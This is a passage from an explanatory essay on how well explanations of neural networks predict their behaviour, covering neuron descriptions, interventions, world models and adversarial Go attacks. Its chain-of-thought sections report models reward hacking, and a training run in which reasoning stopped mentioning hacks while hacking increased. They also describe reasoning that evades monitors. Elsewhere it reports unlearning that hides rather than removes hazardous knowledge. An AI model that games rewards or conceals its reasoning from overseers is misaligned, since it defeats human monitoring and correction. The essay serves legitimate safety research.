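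Wu and colleagues therefore tested the method on ReLU networks with 256 units per layer. In networks with two hidden layers, its squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's for the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, it was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the method did worse than sampling when it tracked fourth-order cumulants. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* adds that the method is often slower than sampling in wall-clock time, because its code has not been seriously optimized for real hardware.

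The results for rare events are more relevant to ARC's purpose. The researchers changed the last step of some four-layer networks so that it tested whether a number was greater than 3, which happens rarely. They then gave their method about as much computation as 5,695 sampled runs. For events with a probability below 1 in 5,695, sampling on that budget does worse than guessing zero. The new method was off by less than 30 percent for events with probabilities of about 1 in 570,000, which are a hundred times rarer. At least in these networks, deduction can estimate how often something happens even when testing probably wouldn't show it.

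ARC has found methods that compete with sampling on other random problems. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* lists several of these problems, including estimating the chance that a random assignment satisfies a randomly generated logic formula.

In all these cases, the explanation π is empty. Random weights have no special structure to describe, so the algorithm's default assumptions are good enough. The result for wide networks shows that deduction can beat sampling, but it doesn't test ARC's central idea that an algorithm could use an explanation too complex for people.

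### From random networks to trained ones

ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, because every network starts with random weights. For the inductive step, ARC needs a way to update the explanation each time training changes the weights. This will be much harder, since training may make a few high-order cumulants very important, and the present method would leave them out. ARC hopes the algorithm could use the explanation to identify which cumulants to track.

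In 2025, ARC reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the second set of weights is trained. But an ARC researcher wrote in 2026 that the organization didn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem that involved learned or other special structure. He said the next step was to look for good small examples, and that continued failure to find them would be a bad sign.

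Depth is a problem even for random networks. Wu and colleagues don't know whether mechanistic estimates can match sampling as the number of layers grows without limit. In 2026, ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd held a public competition on the question that allowed any method, including sampling. The first phase used networks with 256 units per layer and 32 layers. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best entries tended to be variations of sampling. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a survey posted on the competition's forum, lists methods that track cumulants as "closed as a competitor" at that depth. For the second phase, the organizers made the networks four times wider and half as deep to give cumulant methods a better chance. Entries closed on 17 October 2026.

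Deployed systems also receive inputs from real people, and no formula describes those inputs, so no one can deduce, for example, how often users will ask for help with homework. ARC accepts that researchers must learn this from samples. It argues that sampling inputs is safer than sampling the network's behavior, because training may have shaped the network to look good to its testers, whereas nothing has shaped the world that way.

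ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* compared ways of estimating how often a transformer would produce a particular rare word or piece of a word. ARC then turned to simpler networks, where its researchers could hope to prove results.

Wu and colleagues' broadest conjecture goes well beyond networks with random weights. They suggest that a mechanistic method can match any method of estimation if it has access to the history of how training selected the weights. If they are right, one could reason from the rules of chess and the strengths of two chess programs' strategies to estimate how often one would beat the other, without having them play. They call the conjecture bold, and nobody has proved it.

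In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano (2026) divides ARC's research program into two bets. The first is that everything a computer does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation for a network's behavior isn't much harder than training the network, which he thinks is less than 50 percent likely. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems outdo its researchers.

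The trained networks that ARC more or less understands have at most 32 parameters, whereas Christiano writes about explaining models with trillions. He says he can give the language model GPT-5.6 random mathematics problems and count how many it solves, but he can't predict that number by analyzing how the model works.

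## Experiments that score an explanation by the predictions it allows

Nobody can yet deduce how a large model will behave, but researchers can describe one part of a network in a sentence, give the sentence to someone who hasn't seen that part at work, and measure how much better than guessing she predicts what it does. This experiment tests Hempel's requirement of expectability. If the sentence gives good grounds for expecting the behavior, her predictions should be better than guesses. Researchers call the degree to which a person or another model can make such predictions simulatability.

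### An explainer, a simulator and a score

Steven Bills, Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI automated this procedure in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023) and applied it to GPT-2, a language model from 2019. "Neuron" usually means a unit in a middle layer. A neuron's activation is the number it passes on, and the neuron "fires" when that number is large.

Their explainer was a newer language model, GPT-4. It received passages on which a neuron had fired strongly, along with the neuron's activation at each word, and wrote a short description such as "words about weather". A simulator, also GPT-4, then used the description to estimate the neuron's activation at each word of other passages, on a scale from 0 to 10, without access to the real values. The score was the correlation between the estimates and the real activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall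 exactly together and 0 if they are unrelated.

The table shows how this might go for an invented neuron and two rival descriptions of it.

| Word | Real activation | Estimate from "words about weather" | Estimate from "the word *rain*" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| rain | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| fell | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| on | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leeds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Correlation** | | **0.99** | **0.95** |

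If the neuron responds to weather, the description on the right is wrong, but it still scores 0.95. Testing it on a sentence about snow would reveal the error. A false explanation can predict well when the test cases don't distinguish it from the true one.

Bills and colleagues scored descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in the largest version of GPT-2. Just over 1,000 descriptions, about one in 300, scored 0.8 or more. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata recalls that the project found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding". They rated neurons in a small model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, which meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

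A low score may mean that the neuron has no short description, that the explainer missed it, or that the simulator misused a good one. This is the problem of auxiliary assumptions again, since a failed prediction doesn't show which part of the test was at fault. Most researchers attributed the low scores to the neurons. According to the leading theory, superposition, a network with too few neurons for all its concepts stores unrelated concepts in the same neuron. Researchers therefore trained sparse autoencoders, second networks that re-express the activations as a longer list of "features", only a few of which are active at once. They then described these features instead of the neurons.

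### Higher scores in 2026

Neurons look much more interpretable in recent work. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied a Chinese open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The researchers work at Goodfire, an interpretability company that Cammarata has since joined. They had AI agents run experiments on each neuron before writing its description, rather than asking a model to write one from a list of passages. They then tested the descriptions in several ways.

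In the detection test, a judge model read a description of a neuron and decided whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text. That is impressive compared with the 2023 figures, but the task is easier than estimating an activation at every word, and random text is easy to tell apart from, say, a weather report. As with the cancer-screening figures, interpreting this result also requires a base rate. If a neuron fires strongly in only one passage in a thousand, and the judge is right 95 percent of the time on both kinds of passage, about 98 percent of the passages it picks out would be false positives.

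In a harder test, a model used the description to write new text, which made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The description allowed a prediction about something nobody had observed, as Torricelli's explanation did when he worked out how high mercury should stand. A description that only summarized old passages would probably fail this test.

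Tigges and colleagues also found that strong activations matter most. When they set the weakest 92.2 percent of activations to zero at every step, the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9 percent. Their descriptions were more precise for strong activations than for weak ones, so they work best where the model depends on the neuron most. But the loss is an average over ordinary text, so it would hardly change if some of the weak activations mattered only for answering one dangerous question in a million.

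### Whether a neuron has one job

Cammarata's essay, which he calls informal and "a working hypothesis", argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. The most famous example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

He also retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its design, keeping its size and training data the same. He and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original's last layer, but he says 99 to 100 percent of those in the improved version are easy to interpret. This is the best evidence in the essay because only the design changed, and it suggests that a network's design affects how easy it is to interpret.

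For language models, Cammarata relies on a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Its neurons can have positive or negative activations, and he counts each sign as a separate "pole". He estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. He warns that the numbers depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single job.

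What counts as a single job is a more serious question than he allows. One of his neurons began by detecting the letters "iy", grew during training to detect "diy", and then came to detect "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The connection is obvious once somebody points it out, but a person who knew only that the neuron detects "iy" would never have expected it to fire on "do it yourself". A link found afterwards doesn't make the behavior predictable from the description, and an ingenious person can find a link between almost any two things. The detection and simulation tests guard against this because the simulator has only the information in the description.

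Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim That AI Models May Be Easier* (2026) summarizes two other researchers' doubts about the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford thinks the essay is little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the top models.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, independently supports part of the claim. Shone and Dunlap examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a different quantity from Cammarata's 90 percent, because a neuron could do one job in recipes and another in legal documents without ever doing both at once.

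One of their examples shows why the output matters. A neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "John" as an output when the text is about either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John, and the two topics seem unrelated until the neuron's output is considered. Cammarata found something similar in a neuron for the *Titanic*, which also seemed to fire on unrelated text. It was often detecting that the next word would be "boat", which his tool had missed because it analyzed only the preceding words.

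So some of the low scores in 2023 probably reflected bad explanations rather than unreadable neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as autoencoder features, and they trace the causes of a model's outputs directly through the neurons. If that holds up, researchers may not need a separate autoencoder to make a model readable.

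### Interventions

A good description of when a neuron fires doesn't show that the neuron affects the network's output. To find out whether it does, researchers set its activation to zero or to another value and see how the output changes.

Such interventions test more than prediction does because they create situations that ordinary inputs never produce. In ordinary photographs, cows and grass usually appear together, so the explanations "this neuron helps the network recognize cows" and "this neuron helps it recognize grass" predict nearly the same labels. Switching off the neuron should impair recognition of one more than the other. Similarly, the law y = a − b fails once someone breaks a middle unit of the two-input network.

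Tigges and colleagues combined the two kinds of test. They switched a neuron off and measured the damage to the model's predictions. Then, in the range where the neuron fires strongly, they replaced its real activations with the simulator's estimates. The estimates repaired 73 percent of the damage they could have repaired. An error in the estimates therefore counts against a description only to the extent that the model uses that activation, which a plain correlation can't take into account.

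A false explanation can predict a model's answers well, so that only looking inside the model would expose it. For example, developers sometimes try to make a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge, such as how to attack computer systems, and check the result by asking questions. If the model now answers badly, the obvious explanation is that it no longer knows the facts, and this predicts its answers to similar questions well. Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models produced by several unlearning methods in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Anyone who relied on the explanation would be wrong about what the model might do if someone found a way to bring the knowledge back.

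Negative results are harder to interpret. If switching off one neuron has no effect, the neuron may be irrelevant, or other neurons may serve the same function. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

Positive results can also mislead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a brain-imaging study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people, and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found apparent responses in parts of the salmon's brain because it made so many comparisons that some were bound to look significant by chance. The paper cites similar results for AI, in which many popular methods, including some based on interventions, produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

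Switching off some neurons in a network with random weights will change its output more than switching off others, so a researcher who looks for an important neuron will find one even though the network has learned nothing. Meloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against specific alternatives. At the least, an explanation of a trained network should do better than the best one the same method can find for an untrained network.

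### From readable neurons to a readable network

Suppose that Cammarata is right and almost every neuron has a short, accurate description. We could then understand almost any neuron by reading its description, but there would be a great many to read. In each layer, Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the groups that the model selects. For a network with 40 such layers, explaining how it chose one word would still take 12,800 descriptions, plus an account of how the neurons affect one another.

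The number of neurons needed for each token seems to grow with the size of the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9 percent rise in loss each time. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest has so many more neurons that it still needed about twenty times as many for each token.

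Small errors may also add up. If an argument from input to output used 50 descriptions, each independently right 95 percent of the time, all 50 would be right only about 8 percent of the time. Networks can tolerate some errors, so the real situation may be better, but someone would have to show that. Gross and colleagues ran into the same problem in their proofs.

This may be why Cammarata and Hilton disagree so sharply about the same kind of network. Cammarata counts neurons whose function he can name. Hilton works at ARC, which wants to deduce a network's behavior from its structure but could not do so even for its 432-parameter network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think neural networks show the limits of reductionism, because researchers know what each part computes but still can't predict how the system will behave.

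The text in these tests also differs from the situations people worry about. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the blogger testingthewaters recalls that researchers took up interpretability partly to anticipate harmful behavior nobody had yet seen. Descriptions that predict neurons' activity well on familiar kinds of text may be of little use for predicting it on a very different prompt.

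Readable neurons are useful, though. In their second paper, Shone and Dunlap picked out neurons that detect harmful text. These usually worked better than a keyword search but worse than a classifier trained on labeled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviors that researchers had deliberately hidden in models, so a person can learn that a model contains something suspicious without understanding the rest of it.

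### Ranking explanations that predict equally well

When two explanations score equally, researchers need another reason to choose between them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw on several traditions in the philosophy of science to list "explanatory virtues", properties that tend to indicate that an explanation is true. An explanation counts as mechanistic only if it is falsifiable and traces a chain of causes. Among explanations that qualify, the most important virtues are simplicity, fruitfulness and being "hard to vary".

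Fruitfulness means success on data that were not available when someone made the explanation. "Words about weather" is more fruitful than "the word *rain*" if the next passage is about snow. The idea of being hard to vary comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who objects to explanations that people can easily adjust to fit whatever happens. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give it a mathematical form. Let Acc(E) be the probability that explanation E gives to the observed data, and k(E) a measure of its complexity:

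```
hv(E) = log(Acc(E)) - k(E)
```

An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would raise this quantity. For example, suppose we measure both terms in bits, and a description gives the neuron's real behavior a probability of 0.95 on most passages but only 0.05 on a few. Adding "except in passage 312" raises the probability for that passage from 0.05 to 0.95, which gains log2(19), or about 4.2 bits. But specifying one passage out of a thousand takes about 10 bits, so the edit makes the description worse. Adding "and words about snow" would improve the description if it took 20 bits and corrected 30 passages, because those corrections would gain about 127 bits.

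The formula penalizes the kind of repairs that could make any theory fit the results. Its weakness is that different measures of complexity can rank the same explanations differently. A simple but false account could also score well, so showing that a description matches the steps inside the network still requires an intervention.

### When the simulator is a model too

The main reason to use a model as the simulator is scale, since no team of people could have checked 307,200 descriptions word by word. The simulator is as opaque as the network under study, but the descriptions are in ordinary language and the scores are public, so anyone can read a description, try it on a new passage and dispute the result.

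The drawback is that nobody knows exactly what the simulator adds. A D-N explanation states all its premises. A simulator combines the description with everything it learned in training, possibly including how neurons in language models usually behave. If it predicts correctly, the description and this unstated knowledge together gave grounds for expecting the result, but the description may have contributed very little.

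Researchers can check for this by giving the simulator a wrong description, or none, and seeing how far the score drops. They can also give a sample of the same tasks to people. If a description works for GPT-4 but not for any human reader, it doesn't give people understanding, but it may still be good evidence that a regularity exists, and it may be enough for a machine that monitors another machine. ARC wants something close to this from its explanations, except that it would replace the simulator with an algorithm whose reasoning is known to be deductive.

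### People as simulators

The results for people are less encouraging than the results for models. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested five methods of explaining models that classify text or tabular data. In one kind of test, people studied some of a model's outputs with explanations, then predicted its outputs on new inputs. In the other, they saw one input with its output and explanation, then predicted what the model would do if the input were slightly different. Hase and Bansal compared people's accuracy with and without explanations, and found clear evidence of a benefit in very few cases. One method helped people make predictions about tabular data, and another helped them predict the model's output on altered inputs.

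They also asked people to rate the explanations, and the ratings did not predict which explanations had helped. People evidently can't tell from reading an explanation whether it will let them predict the model, so their satisfaction with an explanation is poor evidence that they understand the model.

An explanation can do harm if it makes people overconfident. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal, Tongshuang Wu and colleagues had people make decisions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. People did better with the system than without it, but explanations of its recommendations did not improve their decisions further. The explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct.

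A study of chess players suggests that people may learn an AI's concepts better by working through examples than by being given verbal explanations. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) describes how Been Kim of Google DeepMind had grandmasters learn concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human. They solved positions that illustrated a concept, without verbal explanation. They got better at solving puzzles, and their comments suggested that they had grasped some of the ideas behind the program's moves, although it was hard to judge how completely.

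Some of the improvement may have come from practice, but the experiment is still relevant to whether people can acquire concepts they lack, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi assume in their Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Grandmasters are the most favorable test case because they already know nearly everything about chess that humans know. A player who finds the right move but can't say why has learned something, like Galileo's gunners, but she can't offer an explanation that anyone else could test.

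### Models that explain themselves

Researchers can also score a language model's explanations of its own answers this way. Suppose a model answers that a sparrow can fly and gives the reason that birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer that an ostrich can fly too. If it answers that an ostrich can't, its explanation was a bad guide to its behavior, even though that answer is correct. Yanda Chen, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues (2023) ran this kind of test in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* The predictions people made from the explanations were often wrong, and explanations that people found more plausible did not lead to better predictions.

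In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues changed the cause of a model's answer to see whether its explanation would change too. They showed models a series of multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) on the next question, even when it was wrong. Their explanations gave plausible reasons for the wrong answer and almost never mentioned the pattern. In another version, the user suggested a wrong answer, and one model's accuracy fell by about 36 percentage points.

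Newer models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The chain of thought is more likely to be a real explanation than a justification written afterwards, because the answer depends partly on it. Developers rely on it to catch models that cheat. A common form of cheating is reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut to a high grade, such as writing a program that passes the tests without solving the problem.

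Google described by accident how such an explanation can go bad. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, reported on a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts had mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well. It was a small run, and no product uses the resulting model. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the course of training:

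| | Change |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | down 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who judged the model by its reasoning would have concluded that it was cheating far less, when it was cheating more. If the signs of hacking fairly measure the number of hacks, there were 1,260 hacks at the end for every 1,000 at the start. Hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 112 to about 459, while hacks that it did mention fell only from 888 to about 801. On that assumption, most of the drop in hacking words came from the model writing less about each hack.

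In a comparable run without this penalty on the reasoning, the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty probably caused the change. An explanation that scores well on prediction can therefore score worse later. The model's reasoning was a fairly reliable guide to hacking early in training, but it became less reliable because training had acted on the reasoning itself.

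A model might also leave things out deliberately. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that the leading reasoning models were bad at following instructions about what their reasoning should contain. A model that can't control its reasoning when asked to is less likely to be able to disguise it. But Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, had stronger control than any current model. Nobody knew this when the model was released, because the test didn't exist yet.

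OpenAI's later work is less reassuring. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied two abilities that would make a model's written reasoning less informative. The first, solving problems without writing any reasoning down, improved as models got better at predicting text in the first stage of training, and with some changes to their design. The second, controlling what the written reasoning contains, can improve with reinforcement learning (training by reward) and with training on text from other models. Wang and colleagues call their measures of both abilities imperfect, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

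This is awkward because better text prediction is one of developers' main goals. A weak model may have to write out its steps to solve a hard problem, so its written reasoning records part of the computation. As the model improves, it can do more of the computation inside the network, where a reader of the text can't see it.

Developers may be able to make a model's reasoning more informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, add a training stage that rewards a model for reasoning that carries information about its output. They tested it on three models whose reasoning had become less informative, for instance because earlier training had rewarded the model for fooling a monitor, and monitoring improved in all three. In models whose reasoning had not degraded in this way, the extra training also made unsafe answers easier to predict from the reasoning.

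The method rewards what a simulator measures, so a high score afterwards is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. Text can help predict an answer without having led to it, just as a barometer can help predict a storm without causing it. Researchers could test whether the reasoning led to the answer by altering a step and seeing whether the answer changes as the altered step implies.

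## Experiments on whether accurate prediction means the underlying law was learned

Many networks make predictions about the world, for example about planets, particles or the next move in a game. A network that predicts orbits almost perfectly may have learned the law of gravity or something else that gives the same answers.

For example, suppose someone tests the two-input network only on pairs in which a is at least as large as b. The rules y = a − b and y = ReLU(a − b) would both fit every result, even though the latter describes a network whose second unit is broken. More tests of this kind could not distinguish the two rules, but the pair a = 5, b = 7 would, because a − b is −2 and ReLU(a − b) is 0.

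Rivals like this always exist. If a rule f fits measurements at the points x1 to xn, then for any number c so does

```
g(x) = f(x) + c (x - x1)(x - x2) ... (x - xn)
```

because the added term is zero at every measured point. Someone who has seen 1, 2 and 3 produce 1, 2 and 3 will expect 4 to produce 4, but with c = 1 the rival rule gives 10. People usually dismiss such rules as contrived, but training may not favor the rules that people find natural. Testing a network on new inputs eliminates many rivals, though only those that disagree somewhere in the range the testers draw from.

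### A network trained on orbits

Kepler described a planet's orbit as an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Newton's law of gravitation implies those ellipses and much else. Under this law, the force between a planet and its star is proportional to m1m2/r², where m1 and m2 are their masses and r is the distance between them.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked which of these a network learns from data on planets' positions. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems to predict each next position. On systems outside its training data, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A hundred steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet had not moved.

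People who understand a theory can apply it to a new problem after seeing very little data. The researchers tested the network for this ability by fine-tuning it, or training it further, on small sets of examples from related tasks. In one version, the right answers were simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities. The fine-tuned network often gave similar answers for systems in very different states and different answers for systems in nearly the same state.

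They also fine-tuned it to predict forces. Given the true force at 1 percent of the points on the orbits of our own eight planets, it predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on thousands of other systems and used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits, to describe its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems:

| Sample | Formula for the force |
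|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m2) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m1)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m1)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m1) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m2)) |

Three of the five formulas leave out distance. For comparison, the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple program that estimates a force from the two most similar known cases. The same search then found Newton's law in all five samples.

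That comparison favors the simple program, because a small planet's mass barely affects its orbit and the network was given only positions. Vafa and colleagues partly corrected for this by also giving the network two true forces from each test system. They then trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses can be inferred from the motion, but the search still returned an incorrect formula, m1/e^r.

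They conclude that the network behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because all five formulas describe one fine-tuned network, which computes a single function. When no short formula fits a function, a search program still returns one, and it may well return different formulas for different samples. The results show that the network's force predictions don't follow Newton's law, but they don't show that the network switches between laws.

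Their experiments with the board game Othello show more clearly what a network might learn instead. Networks trained on game records almost always predicted a legal next move. When the researchers fine-tuned these networks to reconstruct the board, the networks often produced a wrong board that allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. A network doesn't need to tell such boards apart to predict a legal move.

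Similarly, the training data on orbits could not have favored Newton's laws over Kepler's. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another because it is small, so every planet followed an exact ellipse and Kepler's laws fitted all ten million systems.

### Whether the test erased what it was looking for

Fine-tuning changes a network's weights, so it may destroy the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment without changing the trained network. They used a linear probe, which estimates the force as a weighted sum of the numbers in one layer. On 50 sets of orbits unlike those in training, the probe's estimates had a 0.91 correlation with the true forces. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05. A probe on the raw positions reached only 0.45, so much of the first probe's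 accuracy evidently came from the network's computation.

Internò and colleagues blame the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. Fine-tuning weakened the network's representation of speed and distance but not of mass. Their account explains the failure on our solar system better than it explains the five formulas, which came from a network fine-tuned on systems with many different stars. Symbolic regression on the probe's estimates gave 1/r² plus a leftover term, so even without fine-tuning, the network represented Newton's law only approximately.

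Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. In a simulation of an exploding star, all the networks predicted poorly, and the linear probe's estimates of the star's internal energy never correlated with the true values above about 0.2. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, presumably by teaching the network to estimate the energy.

But a successful probe doesn't prove that the network uses the law. Accurate predictions of an orbit already contain information about the force. If a planet moves 10 units in one step and 9 in the next, its motion has changed by −1, and the force is proportional to that change. A network could track such changes without any rule that relates them to distance. A stronger test would be to alter the distance recorded inside the network and check whether the predicted path bends as Newton's law requires.

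### When the better predictor has the less general law

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the original failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol, so the network had to learn from examples which symbols stood for neighboring places. It learned this only roughly, so it could not have calculated distances accurately.

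The bins are also too coarse to show most of the force. Each bin is 1/70 as wide as the distance from the earth to the sun. From one week to the next, the sun's pull changes the weekly movement of the earth by about one bin and that of Jupiter by about 1/27 of a bin.

Liu and colleagues trained new networks on unrounded coordinates, with some noise added to make them more robust, and varied how many past positions each network could use. They then measured how well a linear probe could recover the shape of the ellipse and the force:

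| Past positions available | R² for the ellipse | R² for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

A network given 100 of a planet's positions can fit an ellipse and continue the curve, as Kepler would have done. If it is given only two, it has roughly the planet's position and velocity, which are enough to predict the motion with Newton's law. The networks that fit ellipses made better long-range predictions, because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise. Ranking the networks by predictive success would therefore have favored the ones with the less general law. The researchers knew to try two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law.

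In a later study, *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) also found accurate prediction without the correct physics. They trained similar networks and fine-tuned them on 25 forces per orbit. For the plain network, the average cosine between the predicted and true directions of the force was 0.337, an angle of about 70 degrees. Measuring positions from the star and adding a training goal about change over time raised the cosine to 0.544, or about 57 degrees. These figures come from a single training run and from the kind of fine-tuning that Internò and colleagues criticize.

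Their orbit forecasts don't have that problem, because they involved no fine-tuning. A real planet's angular momentum stays constant, so Christou and colleagues measured how far it drifted in the forecasts. The table gives averages over three training runs, and lower numbers are better in both columns.

| Network | Error in position | Drift in angular momentum |
|---|---|---|
| Positions measured from the star | 0.203 | 0.454 |
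| The same, with the goal about change over time | 0.140 | 0.727 |
| The same, with built-in geometry instead of that goal | 0.063 | 0.608 |

Both additions made the forecasts more accurate and the physics worse.

Making a network larger may not help either. *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (2026) trained transformers of several sizes to predict the next state of an artificial world. All of them correctly predicted every step they had seen in training, but fewer than 1 percent of the steps held out from it. The same network, trained on the same paths by a different method, correctly predicted 97 percent of the held-out steps. The paths therefore contained enough information to learn the rule, but the networks trained in the ordinary way had learned a different rule that also fitted those paths.

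### Networks that found the right quantity

Particle physics provides a case that points the other way. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider look for particles that decay almost immediately, so they have to work out a particle's mass from whatever it decays into. If it decays into two photons with energies E1 and E2 that fly apart at an angle θ, its mass m is given by

```
m² = 2 E1 E2 (1 - cos θ)
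```

in units where the speed of light is 1. For example, two photons of 62.5 GeV (a unit of energy) flying in opposite directions give a mass of 125 GeV, which is that of the Higgs boson. When physicists plot this mass for many collisions, a new particle appears as a bump.

Boge and de Regt, in *Machine Learning Discoveries and Scientific Understanding in Particle Physics*, describe two experiments with networks that separate collisions of interest from the background. In 2014, Baldi and colleagues trained networks on basic measurements such as momenta and angles. Adding quantities that physicists calculate from these, such as the mass, brought no real benefit. In 2018, Chang and colleagues removed the information about mass by weighting the collisions so that every range of masses counted equally. If one range contained 400 collisions and the next contained 100, each collision in the fuller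 range counted a quarter as much. This removed the bump in the distribution of masses, and a network that had been very successful then failed badly.

Together, the experiments suggest that such networks compute the mass, or something closely tied to it, without being given it. The experiments don't show which units do this or by what steps. The test also depended on the researchers already knowing which quantity to remove. Boge and de Regt doubt that someone without this concept of mass would have noticed what was missing.

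A 2020 experiment by Iten and colleagues contrasts with the orbit study. A network had to predict where the sun and planets would appear from the earth, and all its information had to pass through a layer of only a few units. Those units came to track angles around the sun, as in Copernicus's system. A narrow layer forces a network to find a compact description, whereas the orbit network was large enough to use any method that predicted well.

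Building some physics into a network helps too. *Recovering Irreducible Three-Body Interactions with Lagrangian Neural Networks* (2026) used networks designed around the equations of mechanics to learn a force that acts among three particles at once. Symbolic regression recovered the correct formula from the network almost exactly. When the search left out the angles between the particles, the best formula had an R² of only about 0.4 against the true law. So even when a network has learned the right law, people may fail to extract it if they search with the wrong concepts.

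### Go programs and rings of stones

Researchers can have a computer search for cases where a system fails, instead of choosing test cases by hand. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) did this by training a second program to beat KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human. The most effective strategy in the paper centers on a group of stones connected in a ring.

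KataGo looks ahead before it moves, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches. The attack could beat KataGo even at ten million visits per move, so more search was not a reliable defense. One of the researchers, an expert player, also learned the strategy and convincingly beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the retrained program. A new attack with a larger, oblong ring won 56 percent of its games when KataGo made 65,536 visits per move. The original attack had won more often against the undefended program, so the extra training helped but did not eliminate the weakness.

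KataGo seems to have judged whether a group of stones was safe more by the particular shapes in its training than by a general rule, which should work for a ring of any size. Large rings are rare in ordinary games, so a program that misjudges them can still beat every human champion.

### Right on average and right every time

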